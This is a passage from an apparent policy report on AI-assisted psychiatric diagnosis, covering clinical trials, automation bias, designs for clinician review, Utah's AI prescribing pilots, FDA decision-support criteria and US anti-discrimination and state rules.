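In an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' reasoning compared with conventional resources. Later trials used newer models or built the LLM into the way doctors worked. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians and an AI each gave an opinion, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* gave doctors fixed suggestions on complex kidney cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care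 Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, with or without an assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses.

| Trial | Doctors without the LLM | Doctors with the LLM | LLM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Difference of 2 points, which could be chance | | 16 points above both groups |
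| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 90% |
| Nephrology trial | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 62.3% | 74.6% | Not compared here |

The last two rows show how often the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. In both trials, the doctors without the LLM had no other reference sources, which probably made the LLM look more useful than it would in a clinic. The Spanish study has an author who works for the company that makes the assistant.

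In the nephrology trial, doctors rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the LLM's answer. The Spanish results are less clear. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis, compared with 38.8% of those who couldn't. The 17-point difference could have been due to chance. Measuring automation bias requires a comparison group like this, because doctors can make the same mistake as the software on a hard case without seeing its suggestion.

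*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that all 60 doctors in the trial had received AI training, so the trial tested what trained doctors gain from using an LLM, not what the training adds. KAUST nevertheless credits the training with a gain of 27.5 percentage points in diagnostic accuracy.

Removing doctors from psychiatric diagnosis would be a mistake for now, even though the LLM alone scored higher than doctors using it in several of these trials. A written kidney case contains the facts needed to solve it, whereas a psychiatric label often depends on information nobody has asked the patient for.

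### How much a review improves the labels

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, of whom 10% had the disorder, the software gave 80 correct labels and 180 false ones. Suppose that clinicians now review all 260. They reject 60% of the false labels, but also mistakenly reject 10% of the correct ones:

| Per 1,000 patients | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 80 | 72 |
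| False labels | 180 | 72 |
| Missed diagnoses | 20 | 28 |
| PPV | 31% | 50% |

The review removes 108 false labels, a large improvement, but half of the remaining labels are wrong. At ten minutes per label, the review takes about 43 hours, more than a full working week for one clinician. The rejection rates are invented for illustration, and a clinic would have to measure its own.

Whether a PPV of 50% is good enough depends on how the label is used. With the harm ratios used earlier, the review cuts harm from 260 units to 184 if the label only prompts a phone call, and from 560 to 244 if it goes straight into the record. But labelling nobody would do only 100 units of harm in the second case, so the clinic still shouldn't enter these labels in the record without a fuller assessment. To reach the 75% PPV required for direct entry, reviewers would have to reject about 87% of the false labels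 while rejecting only 10% of the correct ones.

Reviewers in a hurry will do worse. If the clinic allows three minutes a label, the review takes 13 hours instead of 43. If the reviewers then reject only 20% of the false labels and 5% of the correct ones, the PPV is 35%, barely better than with no review, but every remaining label carries a clinician's approval and looks more reliable than it is.

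Some labels also take much longer than ten minutes to check. A reviewer can quickly see that a patient described one symptom of depression instead of five, but ruling out past mania means talking to the patient and perhaps a relative. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research finding that people defer to software more as its answers become harder to verify, which would make reviewers least reliable on the labels that most need checking.

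According to the FDA's summary of its November 2025 meeting on mental health devices, a committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting a "human-in-the-loop" requirement with too few people. Chase Chick, who runs an AI company, replied that regulations should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users and hold those professionals accountable if they can't keep up. A clinic can apply the same principle by calculating the review hours it will need before it buys the software. If it can't spare 43 hours for every 1,000 patients, it should have the software assess fewer patients or propose fewer kinds of label.

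### Designing the review

None of the trials above tested a way of reviewing psychiatric diagnoses. The evidence for the main designs comes from other parts of medicine, and some of it is indirect:

| Design | What it is for | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's opinion first | Getting a judgement that the software hasn't influenced | A randomised trial found no significant difference in accuracy from showing the AI's opinion first |
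| Evidence against each criterion | Making gaps and contradictions visible | Experiments tested other kinds of explanation, which sometimes made wrong advice more persuasive |
| Second reader for serious diagnoses | Catching what the first reviewer missed | Common in breast screening, and part of Utah's acne pilot |
| Random audit | Estimating how many errors get through | Part of Utah's pilots, though a primary care study found that auditors often disagreed |
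| Seeded errors | Measuring how many errors reviewers catch | Researchers use planted errors in experiments, and airport security uses fake threats to test baggage screeners |
| Logged overrides | Finding reviewers who accept or ignore everything | A primary care study used similar data to find clinicians who seemed disengaged |

Asking for the clinician's opinion first is sensible but does not reliably prevent errors. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who gave their opinion first scored 82%, compared with 85% when the AI went first. In the study of false reliance, doctors had already answered on their own and still gave up more than a third of their correct answers when the LLM disagreed. The main advantage is that the clinic has a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the software's answer, and can look more closely whenever a diagnosis changed. This adds little work when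 the clinician is seeing the patient anyway, but a lot when software goes through thousands of old records, since clinicians would have to form an opinion on every patient.

A list of the evidence for and against each criterion should be more useful than a paragraph arguing for the diagnosis, although this needs testing. For the man whose doctors never asked about his ten days of barely sleeping, the paragraph would describe his low mood, guilt and poor concentration. The list would also include the line "Past mania or hypomania: not asked". The software should quote the patient's words beside each criterion so that the reviewer can check them. Under the criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), whether US law treats the software as a medical device also depends partly on whether the basis for a recommendation can be reviewed independently.

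If a second clinician reviewed the 144 labels that survived the first review, with the same rejection rates, 65 correct and 29 false labels would remain. The PPV would rise to 69%, but the review would take another 24 hours and 7 more diagnoses would be missed. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two clinicians reading the same misleading note will often make the same mistake. The second reader should therefore not see the first one's decision, and for diagnoses such as bipolar disorder or schizophrenia should preferably speak to the patient. Reserving second review for diagnoses with serious consequences keeps the extra work manageable.

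A random audit should also cover unlabelled patients. In the example, 20 of the 740 unlabelled patients are ill. Auditing a tenth of the 740 would find about two missed cases, so a clinic would need to combine several months of audits to estimate how many it misses. An audit also needs more than one auditor. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), pairs of doctors independently rated the same 1,387 cases, and their agreement about diagnostic errors was only 0.232, where 1 is perfect.

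Seeded errors are the most direct way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. The clinic adds fictional patients with known wrong labels to the review queue and counts how many of those labels the reviewers reject. It should also add some with correct labels, to identify reviewers who reject too many. Estimating the catch rate precisely takes a fairly large number of seeded errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the true rate could be from 36% to 81%, while 100 seeded errors would give an estimate accurate to within about 10 percentage points. The clinic should tell reviewers that it does this, and it must keep the fictional cases out of real records.

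The software can log every decision automatically. In the example, competent reviewers would reject 116 of the 260 labels, or 45%. A reviewer who rejects only 3% is probably not checking, unless the software is much more accurate than the clinic believed. The time spent on each label is also worth recording.

In the primary care study, software rated each visit red, yellow or green, and clinicians could respond to a red rating or leave it. Clinicians using the software began to trigger fewer warnings, which suggests that they learned from it. Auditors found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of the visits that clinicians left in red and 20.5% of those that ended in green. Leaving a warning unresolved was often a mistake, but more than half of the visits left in red had no diagnostic error. Punishing every override would discourage the justified ones, so clinics should use the override log to choose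 cases for discussion.

Clinics could test some of these designs before using them with patients. *SimClinician* (2025) describes a simulated setting for studying how psychologists accept, override or defer AI suggestions in mental health diagnosis. Until someone has compared the designs on psychiatric cases, a small clinic could reasonably start by asking for the clinician's opinion before showing the AI's suggestion, logging every override and inserting some deliberate errors to see whether clinicians catch them. A second reader could check the most serious labels.

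### When the clinic can relax its checks

Checking every label indefinitely is expensive, and it can do harm once the software is accurate enough. Reviewers who reject 60% of false labels and 10% of correct ones remove more correct labels than false ones once the PPV is above 86%. If a false label is three times as bad as a missed case, the review still reduces harm until the PPV reaches about 95%. The clinic therefore needs a way to decide when the software is accurate enough to need less supervision.

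Utah is trying this with acne. In October 2026 the state began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health diagnoses mild to moderate acne and issues first prescriptions to adults. It can choose only from approved creams and other topical treatments, and it refers severe cases and pregnant patients to a human. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages. Two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 patients after that, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives more frequent reviews for the last two stages and only one doctor in the first.)

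The stages depend on results as well as patient numbers. The first lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a severe adverse event or critical failure returns the system to full human review.

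Utah has a psychiatric pilot too, but it covers only renewals. The company Legion Health uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for drugs such as SSRI antidepressants, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy doesn't allow it to start a drug, change a dose or handle antipsychotics. It must pass the patient to a clinician if it finds signs of mania or suicidal thoughts. Even so, the conditions are stricter than for acne:

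| | First acne prescriptions | Psychiatric renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors check every case beforehand | First 100 patients | First 250 requests |
| Doctors check cases afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Agreement required | 95% | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Later checks | 10% monthly sample | Monthly random sample |

Doctors have criticised the state's supervision. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending an earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions, on which it had not been consulted. It warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state now takes new proposals to a working group of the board.

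Returning to full review after a serious problem is a good idea for any clinic. Utah also made a good change to the earlier pilot, which must now fill 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group advances, instead of 250 in total. A psychiatric clinic could set a separate requirement for each disorder, so that good results on depression don't lead to looser checks on bipolar disorder.

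Even if none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 3%. If none of 500 does, it could still be as high as 0.6%, which may be acceptable for a skin cream. Agreement is also an ambiguous measure, because doctors who approve everything without looking will agree with the AI 100% of the time. A clinic that wants to use agreement as a test should get its reviewers' opinions before they see the AI's answer.

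A 95% agreement requirement would be close to meaningless for psychiatric diagnosis. At the level of agreement about major depression in the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians would give the same yes-or-no answer only about 70% of the time. If reviewers agreed with software about the same patients 95% of the time, they would most likely be following it.

Feedback is also much slower than for acne, where a doctor can compare photographs taken a few weeks apart. If the software labels bipolar disorder as depression, the manic episode that could reveal the error may not come for years. Improvement on treatment doesn't prove the label was right, because many depressive episodes end by themselves. Few such errors would show up in twelve weeks, the minimum combined length of the acne pilot's first two stages. By then the label may also have spread to other records, and removing it from them is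 harder than stopping a cream. Utah's own rule is to require more evidence when harm is greater and harder to undo.

A clinic could relax its checks on labels that lead only to a phone call once a comparison with independent diagnoses has shown that the software is accurate enough for that purpose. For labels that go into the record, the clinic should also reassess a sample of labelled and unlabelled patients after six to twelve months, and return to full review whenever the supplier changes the model or its settings. Sampling is a poor safeguard for the most serious diagnoses. If the software wrongly labels five patients as having bipolar disorder in a month, a 10% random sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of them, so a clinician should keep assessing every patient who gets that label.

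## Establishing whether US device law applies

If diagnostic software counts as a medical device under US law, its maker normally has to give the FDA evidence that it works, and must report certain harms and malfunctions once it is on sale. Otherwise, the maker can sell it without showing the FDA anything.

US device law covers diagnostic software by default. The legal definition of a device, quoted in FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), includes products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions". The FDA can also infer what a company intends from the product's design and distribution, so a disclaimer doesn't settle the question.

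The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a device. Such software is excluded only if it meets all four of the Act's criteria.

### The four criteria

The FDA explains how it interprets the criteria in its guidance of 29 January 2026:

| | To be excluded, the software must | Examples that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | Not acquire, process or analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from systems that measure the body | Software that reads brain scans or heart traces |
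| Criterion 2 | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or practice guidelines | Software that uses genetic data with no established relevance to the diagnosis |
| Criterion 3 | Support or give recommendations to a health professional | Software that advises patients, or gives a specific diagnosis instead of options |
| Criterion 4 | Enable the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on the software | Software that hides its inputs, or supports decisions too urgent to review |

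The guidance does not bind the FDA or companies, but the criteria are law. The health secretary can bring an excluded type of software back under device law if the secretary finds that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and allows a period for public comment.

The FDA applies the criteria to each function of a product separately. An ambient scribe's function for proposing diagnoses could therefore be a device even if its function for drafting notes isn't.

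### What changed from the 2022 guidance

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare the new guidance with the version it replaced. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave the clinician one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a patient's risk score for a particular disease.

The FDA still considers that software giving one specific diagnosis fails criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", which means it doesn't plan to enforce the rules. Such software is still legally a device, and as Gonzalez and Newberger point out, the FDA can withdraw its discretion. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, goes too far in describing the software as potentially "non-device".

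The FDA's closest example to psychiatry is software that suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. It may present a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable", if a professional reviews, revises and finalises it. The FDA doesn't explain how improbable the alternatives must be or who decides.

That gap matters more in psychiatry than in most of medicine, because notes often lack the fact that would separate two similar disorders. Developers can't rely on a model to avoid giving a single diagnosis in these cases, since the highest-scoring model in *MENTALBENCH* usually gave one anyway. A company that took the FDA's wording seriously would rarely let its software give a single psychiatric diagnosis.

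The FDA now treats risk scores similarly. At a March 2026 town hall, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency would exercise enforcement discretion over software that gives a single risk score, if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that calculates a patient's risk of depression from questionnaire answers and shows it to a clinician could therefore avoid enforcement, although it would have been a regulated device under the 2022 guidance.

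The new guidance also changes how the FDA treats urgency, which it now considers mainly under criterion 4. Software that raises an alarm about a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, remains a device because the clinician has too little time to check the alarm. An alert that a patient may be about to attempt suicide would probably count as urgent too, but none of the FDA's examples covers it.

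### What a clinician needs in order to check a recommendation

To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- its purpose, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for
- the information it needs, with instructions for obtaining it, its relevance and the quality required
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including the method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their own patients
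- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any that are missing or unexpected

The most important information should come first, with more detail available to those who want it. A developer can take a different approach if a professional can still check the recommendation independently.

The FDA lists a tool that ranks treatments for depression as an example of software it treats as a device. The tool searches a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details, then gives the clinician a prioritised list of authorised treatments. Its purpose and users are clear, the decision isn't urgent, and the clinician can see which facts it took from the record. But it counts as a device because the clinician can't read the full study reports, and the tool doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient or show considerations such as the warnings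 on a drug's label. The FDA doesn't treat a very similar tool for cancer drugs as a device, because that tool supplies all of this information.

An LLM has more in common with another of the failing examples, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Clinicians know that its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but they can't tell which facts from the record it used, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or what most influenced the recommendation.

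At the town hall, the FDA official said that an LLM-based function may meet criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations, but he didn't say what would be sufficient.

Suppose an LLM reads a patient's notes and proposes PTSD. Listing the evidence for each DSM criterion should help reviewers catch errors. It would also suit the FDA's criterion 4, because the psychiatrist could check the diagnosis without understanding the model. The FDA's guidance supports this approach, giving the matching of a patient's data to the criteria in practice guidelines as an example of how to show the way software applied its logic. A fluent paragraph of reasons shouldn't be enough, because the model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached the answer.

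The developer should also publish test results for the version on sale. Describing the data is harder, because a company that builds on another firm's general-purpose model may not know what text that firm used for training. The guidance calls for a description of "the data relied upon" but doesn't specify whether this means all the model's training text or only the data used to develop and test the diagnostic function.

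Criterion 4 also concerns whether a clinician *can* review a recommendation, which doesn't guarantee that they will. The FDA said at the town hall that it has no specific recommendations for the usability tests that might show this, though it may ask a company about them. Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. The citation is weak, but later experiments with psychiatrists and other doctors show that the concern is justified.

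### Classifying four products

The FDA hasn't ruled on the four products below. Their classifications are based on its guidance and on the assumption that the first, second and fourth work only from text.

| Product | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Probable status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of disorders, with evidence, for a psychiatrist | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets if the psychiatrist can check the basis | Not a device |
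| The same tool writing one code into the record unasked | Meets | Meets | Fails | Probably fails | Device, with no discretion |
| Depression score from the sound of speech | Fails | Probably fails | Fails, like any single score | Depends on the design | Device, with no discretion |
| Chatbot telling a patient which disorder they have | Meets | Probably meets | Fails | Fails | Device, though enforcement is uncertain |

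**The ranked list** is based on symptoms and history from notes, so it meets the first two criteria. The FDA gives a prioritised list of diagnostic options as an example of what criterion 3 allows. The result then depends on criterion 4, which a list without evidence would fail.

Even this product might not meet criterion 1 if it also transcribes the consultation, because it then has to process sound. It probably still does if it uses only the words, but the guidance has no example of this. A list of diagnoses can also amount to a single diagnosis in practice, for example if the software gives major depression a 97% probability and three other disorders 1% each. The FDA doesn't explain how it would treat such a list.

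**Writing one code into the record** changes the result, even with the same model and notes. A single code is a specific diagnostic output, so the tool fails criterion 3. It is also unlikely to qualify for discretion, because other disorders will seldom be highly improbable and the FDA's example requires a professional to finalise the diagnosis, but this tool records it first. The FDA also considers the level of automation under criterion 4, and a psychiatrist can't review the basis of a code she doesn't know about.

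The supplier might reply that the tool is administrative, since another part of the Cures Act excludes software for administrative support, including the processing of billing information. That argument is reasonable if the psychiatrist has already written "PTSD" and the software looks up the code. It is much weaker if the software inferred PTSD itself. Software that suggests a code for the psychiatrist to approve falls between these two cases, and could qualify for discretion if it shows the evidence beside the code and no other diagnosis is plausible.

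The speech score is the clearest case. The guidance treats software as a device if it diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough or a spoken sentence. At the town hall, someone asked about software that analyses a short voice recording to make recommendations about mental illness, based on a peer-reviewed study. The official replied that it would probably fail criteria 1 and 2. The discretion for single scores wouldn't cover it, because that discretion applies only to software that meets all the other criteria.

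**The chatbot** fails criterion 3 because it advises a patient. Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk products for patients, such as an app that offers a daily coping technique to people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition. It also has a separate policy on wellness products. According to *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (Moen, 2026), a company may market software that tracks sleep and exercise as something that "may help living well with anxiety", but a claim to treat an anxiety disorder isn't a wellness claim. Telling someone that they have an anxiety disorder is even harder to present as wellness.

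Whether device law applies is least clear for general-purpose chatbots. If a company sells a chatbot for writing emails and answering questions, and a user asks whether she has bipolar disorder, the company can argue that it never intended the product for diagnosis. That argument is weaker if the company advertises the chatbot's medical abilities or designs it to conduct a symptom interview. The guidance on decision support doesn't specify when a chatbot counts as intended for diagnosis.

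A company unsure of its product's status can ask the FDA for a formal view or discuss it in a pre-submission meeting. A clinic should ask its supplier for a written analysis of all four criteria and for any reply from the FDA. The clinic should also check that its settings match the analysis, since switching on automatic coding could turn the first product into the second.

### What the FDA's advisers thought of autonomous diagnosis

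In November 2025 the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about mental health devices that use generative AI (AI that produces new content, such as text, as LLMs do). The panel considered a hypothetical LLM therapist that a clinician prescribes to an adult already diagnosed with major depression.

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes three ways the imaginary manufacturer wanted to expand the product. The company would first sell it without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis. It would then let the product diagnose and treat depression without a clinician, and finally let it do the same for several conditions related to sadness.

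The FDA's later, approved summary records that the committee considered all three changes significantly riskier than the prescription product, and the last one the riskiest. Diagnosis requires ruling out other medical and psychiatric conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, which the summary describes as "tasks current AI systems cannot reliably perform". The first summary, written within a day of the meeting, includes no such statement and reports that the committee saw potential benefits in using the technology for diagnosis.

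Newer models may perform some of these tasks better, but no model can rule out an underactive thyroid without a blood test. Before any such product reached the market, the committee wanted extensive randomised trials, proof that the product could rule out other conditions, and a way for it to stop or call for help when its result was uncertain. The committee also wanted close agreement with clinicians. For depression, a trial would need to compare the product with structured interviews or a panel, because individual clinicians agree so little with one another.

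The committee was strongly uncomfortable with autonomous products for children and adolescents. Its advice doesn't bind the FDA.

### What the FDA has authorised

By late 2026 the FDA hadn't authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, checked the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September and found none among its 1,614 authorisations. MedTech Dive reported the same month that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

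The FDA has authorised AI aids for diagnosing autism, but its briefing for the advisory committee also states that none of its authorised AI devices is for mental health uses. The same briefing counts autism as a mental illness and describes autism diagnosis aids as mental health diagnostics. Moen found six entries for such aids on the FDA's AI list, covering successive versions of the Cognoa and EarliPoint products. The FDA reviewed them under neurology, which may explain the discrepancy. A supplier's claim that the FDA has authorised AI for psychiatric diagnosis may be true only of autism, so a buyer should ask for the exact device and its approved use.

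Some companies can now reach patients without the usual authorisation. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has admitted Limbic, the company behind the NHS intake chatbot, to a pilot along with SonderMind, Cadence and Dexcom. In return, the companies must send the FDA data on how their products perform. Supporters argue that a product could be obsolete by the end of a multi-year trial. Critics say the companies largely set their own safety limits. It isn't clear whether any of the products will propose psychiatric diagnoses, and a place in the pilot doesn't show that a product works.

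The rules may change again. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA press release, 2026). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that it contains 26 questions, including how to assess risk and how to monitor products after they go on sale. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) says the FDA paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. On that scale, a device that recorded a schizophrenia diagnosis without alerting a clinician would rank far above one that suggested the diagnosis to a psychiatrist.

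*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November on its paper about generative AI in medical devices. But the FDA's paper doesn't change policy, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out, so the January guidance still applies to decision support.

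### Kintsugi's attempt to get a speech test authorised

The Californian company Kintsugi tried to get FDA authorization for a product like the speech score. Its slides for the advisory committee describe software that looked for signs of depression and anxiety in 20 seconds of speech. The company tested it against the SCID interview in a prospective, double-blind study.

No similar device was on the market, so Kintsugi needed a De Novo classification, the FDA's route for new types of device with low to moderate risk. Its chief executive, Grace Chang, told the committee in November 2025 that a submission was coming and asked for faster decisions. The company had shut down by mid-February 2026.

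Hart's *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, in The Verge, reports that Kintsugi closed after failing to secure clearance in time and released most of its technology as open source. The FDA had not cleared the product, though readers could easily think it had from Chang's *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, which says the company had spent $30 million and had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance". The FDA doesn't seem to have rejected the product either. Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) states that Kintsugi spent four years dealing with the FDA and $16 million on regulatory work without ever filing its application. Innolitics sells regulatory advice, so it has an interest in presenting the case as a failure of strategy.

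Kintsugi's closure shows that seeking FDA authorisation can cost more than a small company can afford. It doesn't show that the FDA was wrong to want evidence, or that the software was accurate enough for general practice. Anyone who builds a diagnostic product from the released models will still need authorisation.

### Whether the looser policy is a good idea

Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that the January changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Under the old policy, if a patient's symptoms clearly fitted one disorder, a developer could avoid regulation by adding less likely disorders to the software's list, which could introduce false labels. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. Delay also harms patients if it keeps a useful tool from people with unnoticed depression.

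The main objection is that patients may be diagnosed by software that nobody has properly tested. Gonzalez and Newberger worry that the FDA has to some extent put innovation ahead of safety, and note that it made the changes without asking for public comment. If the FDA doesn't enforce the rules, a company can also ignore its duty to report harms and malfunctions. A faulty update could then give patients at 50 clinics false bipolar labels without the FDA finding out.

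The criteria also depend heavily on the kind of data that software uses, which is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A false depression label has the same consequences whether it came from the sound of a patient's voice or the words in her notes, yet the voice product needs FDA authorisation and a ranked list based on the notes may not. The difference is partly justified, because a psychiatrist can check a passage quoted from the notes but can't hear what an algorithm detected in 20 seconds of speech. This justification holds only if the psychiatrist has time to read the passage.

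FDA review also has some value for companies. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) observes that many developers present their products as wellness tools or unregulated decision support, and so lack the credibility that authorisation brings. Clinicians and patients then have no common standard for judging these products.

The looser policy is reasonable for a ranked list of diagnoses that a psychiatrist has time to check against the patient's own words. It is much harder to defend for a single psychiatric diagnosis, because the exception depends on ruling out alternatives that the software may never have assessed. The FDA could answer much of this objection by limiting its discretion to companies that report serious errors and publish their accuracy results, including results for people with no disorder.

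## Meeting health-data, AI and professional rules in the US, EU and UK

Other rules still apply to software that falls outside US device law, and most of them bind the clinic or the clinician rather than the supplier. The rules also differ sharply between countries. A psychiatrist in Houston can use some diagnostic software that no regulator has assessed, but an outside body would have to certify the same product before it could be used in Hamburg.

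### The US ban on discrimination through decision tools

A US federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, bans health organisations from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The rule, published in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), defines these as any tool, automated or not, that an organisation uses to support clinical decisions, which includes both an LLM that proposes diagnoses and a paper PHQ-9.

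The rule applies to organisations that receive financial assistance from the US health department (HHS), as well as to HHS itself and the exchanges that sell health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. DLA Piper (2024) notes that Medicare payments now count as assistance, so the rule covers any clinic that takes them. It generally doesn't apply to a supplier that only sells the software.

Since July 2024, the rule has prohibited clinics from using tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025, it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

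The two newer duties clearly apply to a model that uses age and sex to estimate the chance of bipolar disorder. They may not apply if the model uses the patient's neighbourhood instead, even though neighbourhood can stand in for race. The general ban still applies in that case. It is less clear whether the duties cover an LLM that reads free text, because its developer never defined race as an input, but the first line of the note may describe "a 34-year-old Black man". A clinic should assume that they do, because altering a description like that changed the models' diagnoses in the eating disorder experiment.

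The regulation doesn't specify an audit method or an acceptable gap between groups. An audit like the one described earlier would be good evidence of reasonable effort, especially if the clinic acted on the results.

The definition of disability includes having a record of an impairment or being regarded as having one. A patient wrongly labelled as having bipolar disorder may therefore be protected against discrimination based on that label.

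HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule. It can order a clinic to remedy violations, including for former patients, and can begin the process of suspending or ending its federal funding. In October 2025, a Mississippi court struck down the parts of the wider regulation that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 isn't among the affected provisions listed in the Federal Register notice (2026), so the duties on decision tools remain in force.

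### US model cards are about to disappear

US hospitals can get information about some diagnostic software from their record systems. Since January 2025, certified systems that offer a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built the tool and paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and its known risks. People in the industry call the document containing these facts a model card. The developer also has to manage the risks.

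The model card requirement applies to developers that want federal certification for their record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified systems to take part in some Medicare programmes. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the requirement covers only tools supplied as part of the certified system. A hospital that bought a separate diagnostic product may therefore never have received a model card.

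The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification programme, proposed removing 34 of its 60 criteria. The final rule removes only 14, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still abolishes the model card requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will no longer have to display the information, keep it up to date or manage the tools' risks as a condition of certification.

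The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Developers therefore still have to provide model cards until then. A clinic that uses one of these tools should save a copy of the tool's card now.

ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. The first is believable, since few psychiatrists will read 31 facts about a model during an appointment. But some commenters on the proposal pointed out that the staff who choose and monitor software needed the cards most. The third reason is weak for diagnostic tools. Software that ranks possible psychiatric disorders can fall outside FDA regulation, and the anti-discrimination rule doesn't require accuracy,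 so a tool that was equally bad for everyone could comply.

Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 facts into the purchase contract and asking for them again at every model update. For psychiatric software, the contract should also require results for people without a disorder.

### Where Texas and Illinois differ on diagnosis

Texas and Illinois passed laws in 2025 that treat the use of AI in diagnosis differently. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* expressly allows it, subject to conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* aims to ensure that only qualified people provide therapy, and its definition of therapy services includes diagnosis.

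| | Texas | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Licensed health practitioners, including psychiatrists | Anyone offering therapy to the public, with detailed limits for psychologists, counsellors and other licensed therapists |
| AI and diagnosis | A practitioner may use AI to recommend a diagnosis, but must review the records it creates | AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or detect mental states |
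| What the patient must be told | That the practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | In writing, that AI will be used and why, if it records or transcribes a session. The patient must also consent |
| In force since | 1 September 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
| Usual maximum penalty per violation | $5,000 if negligent, $25,000 if deliberate | $10,000 |

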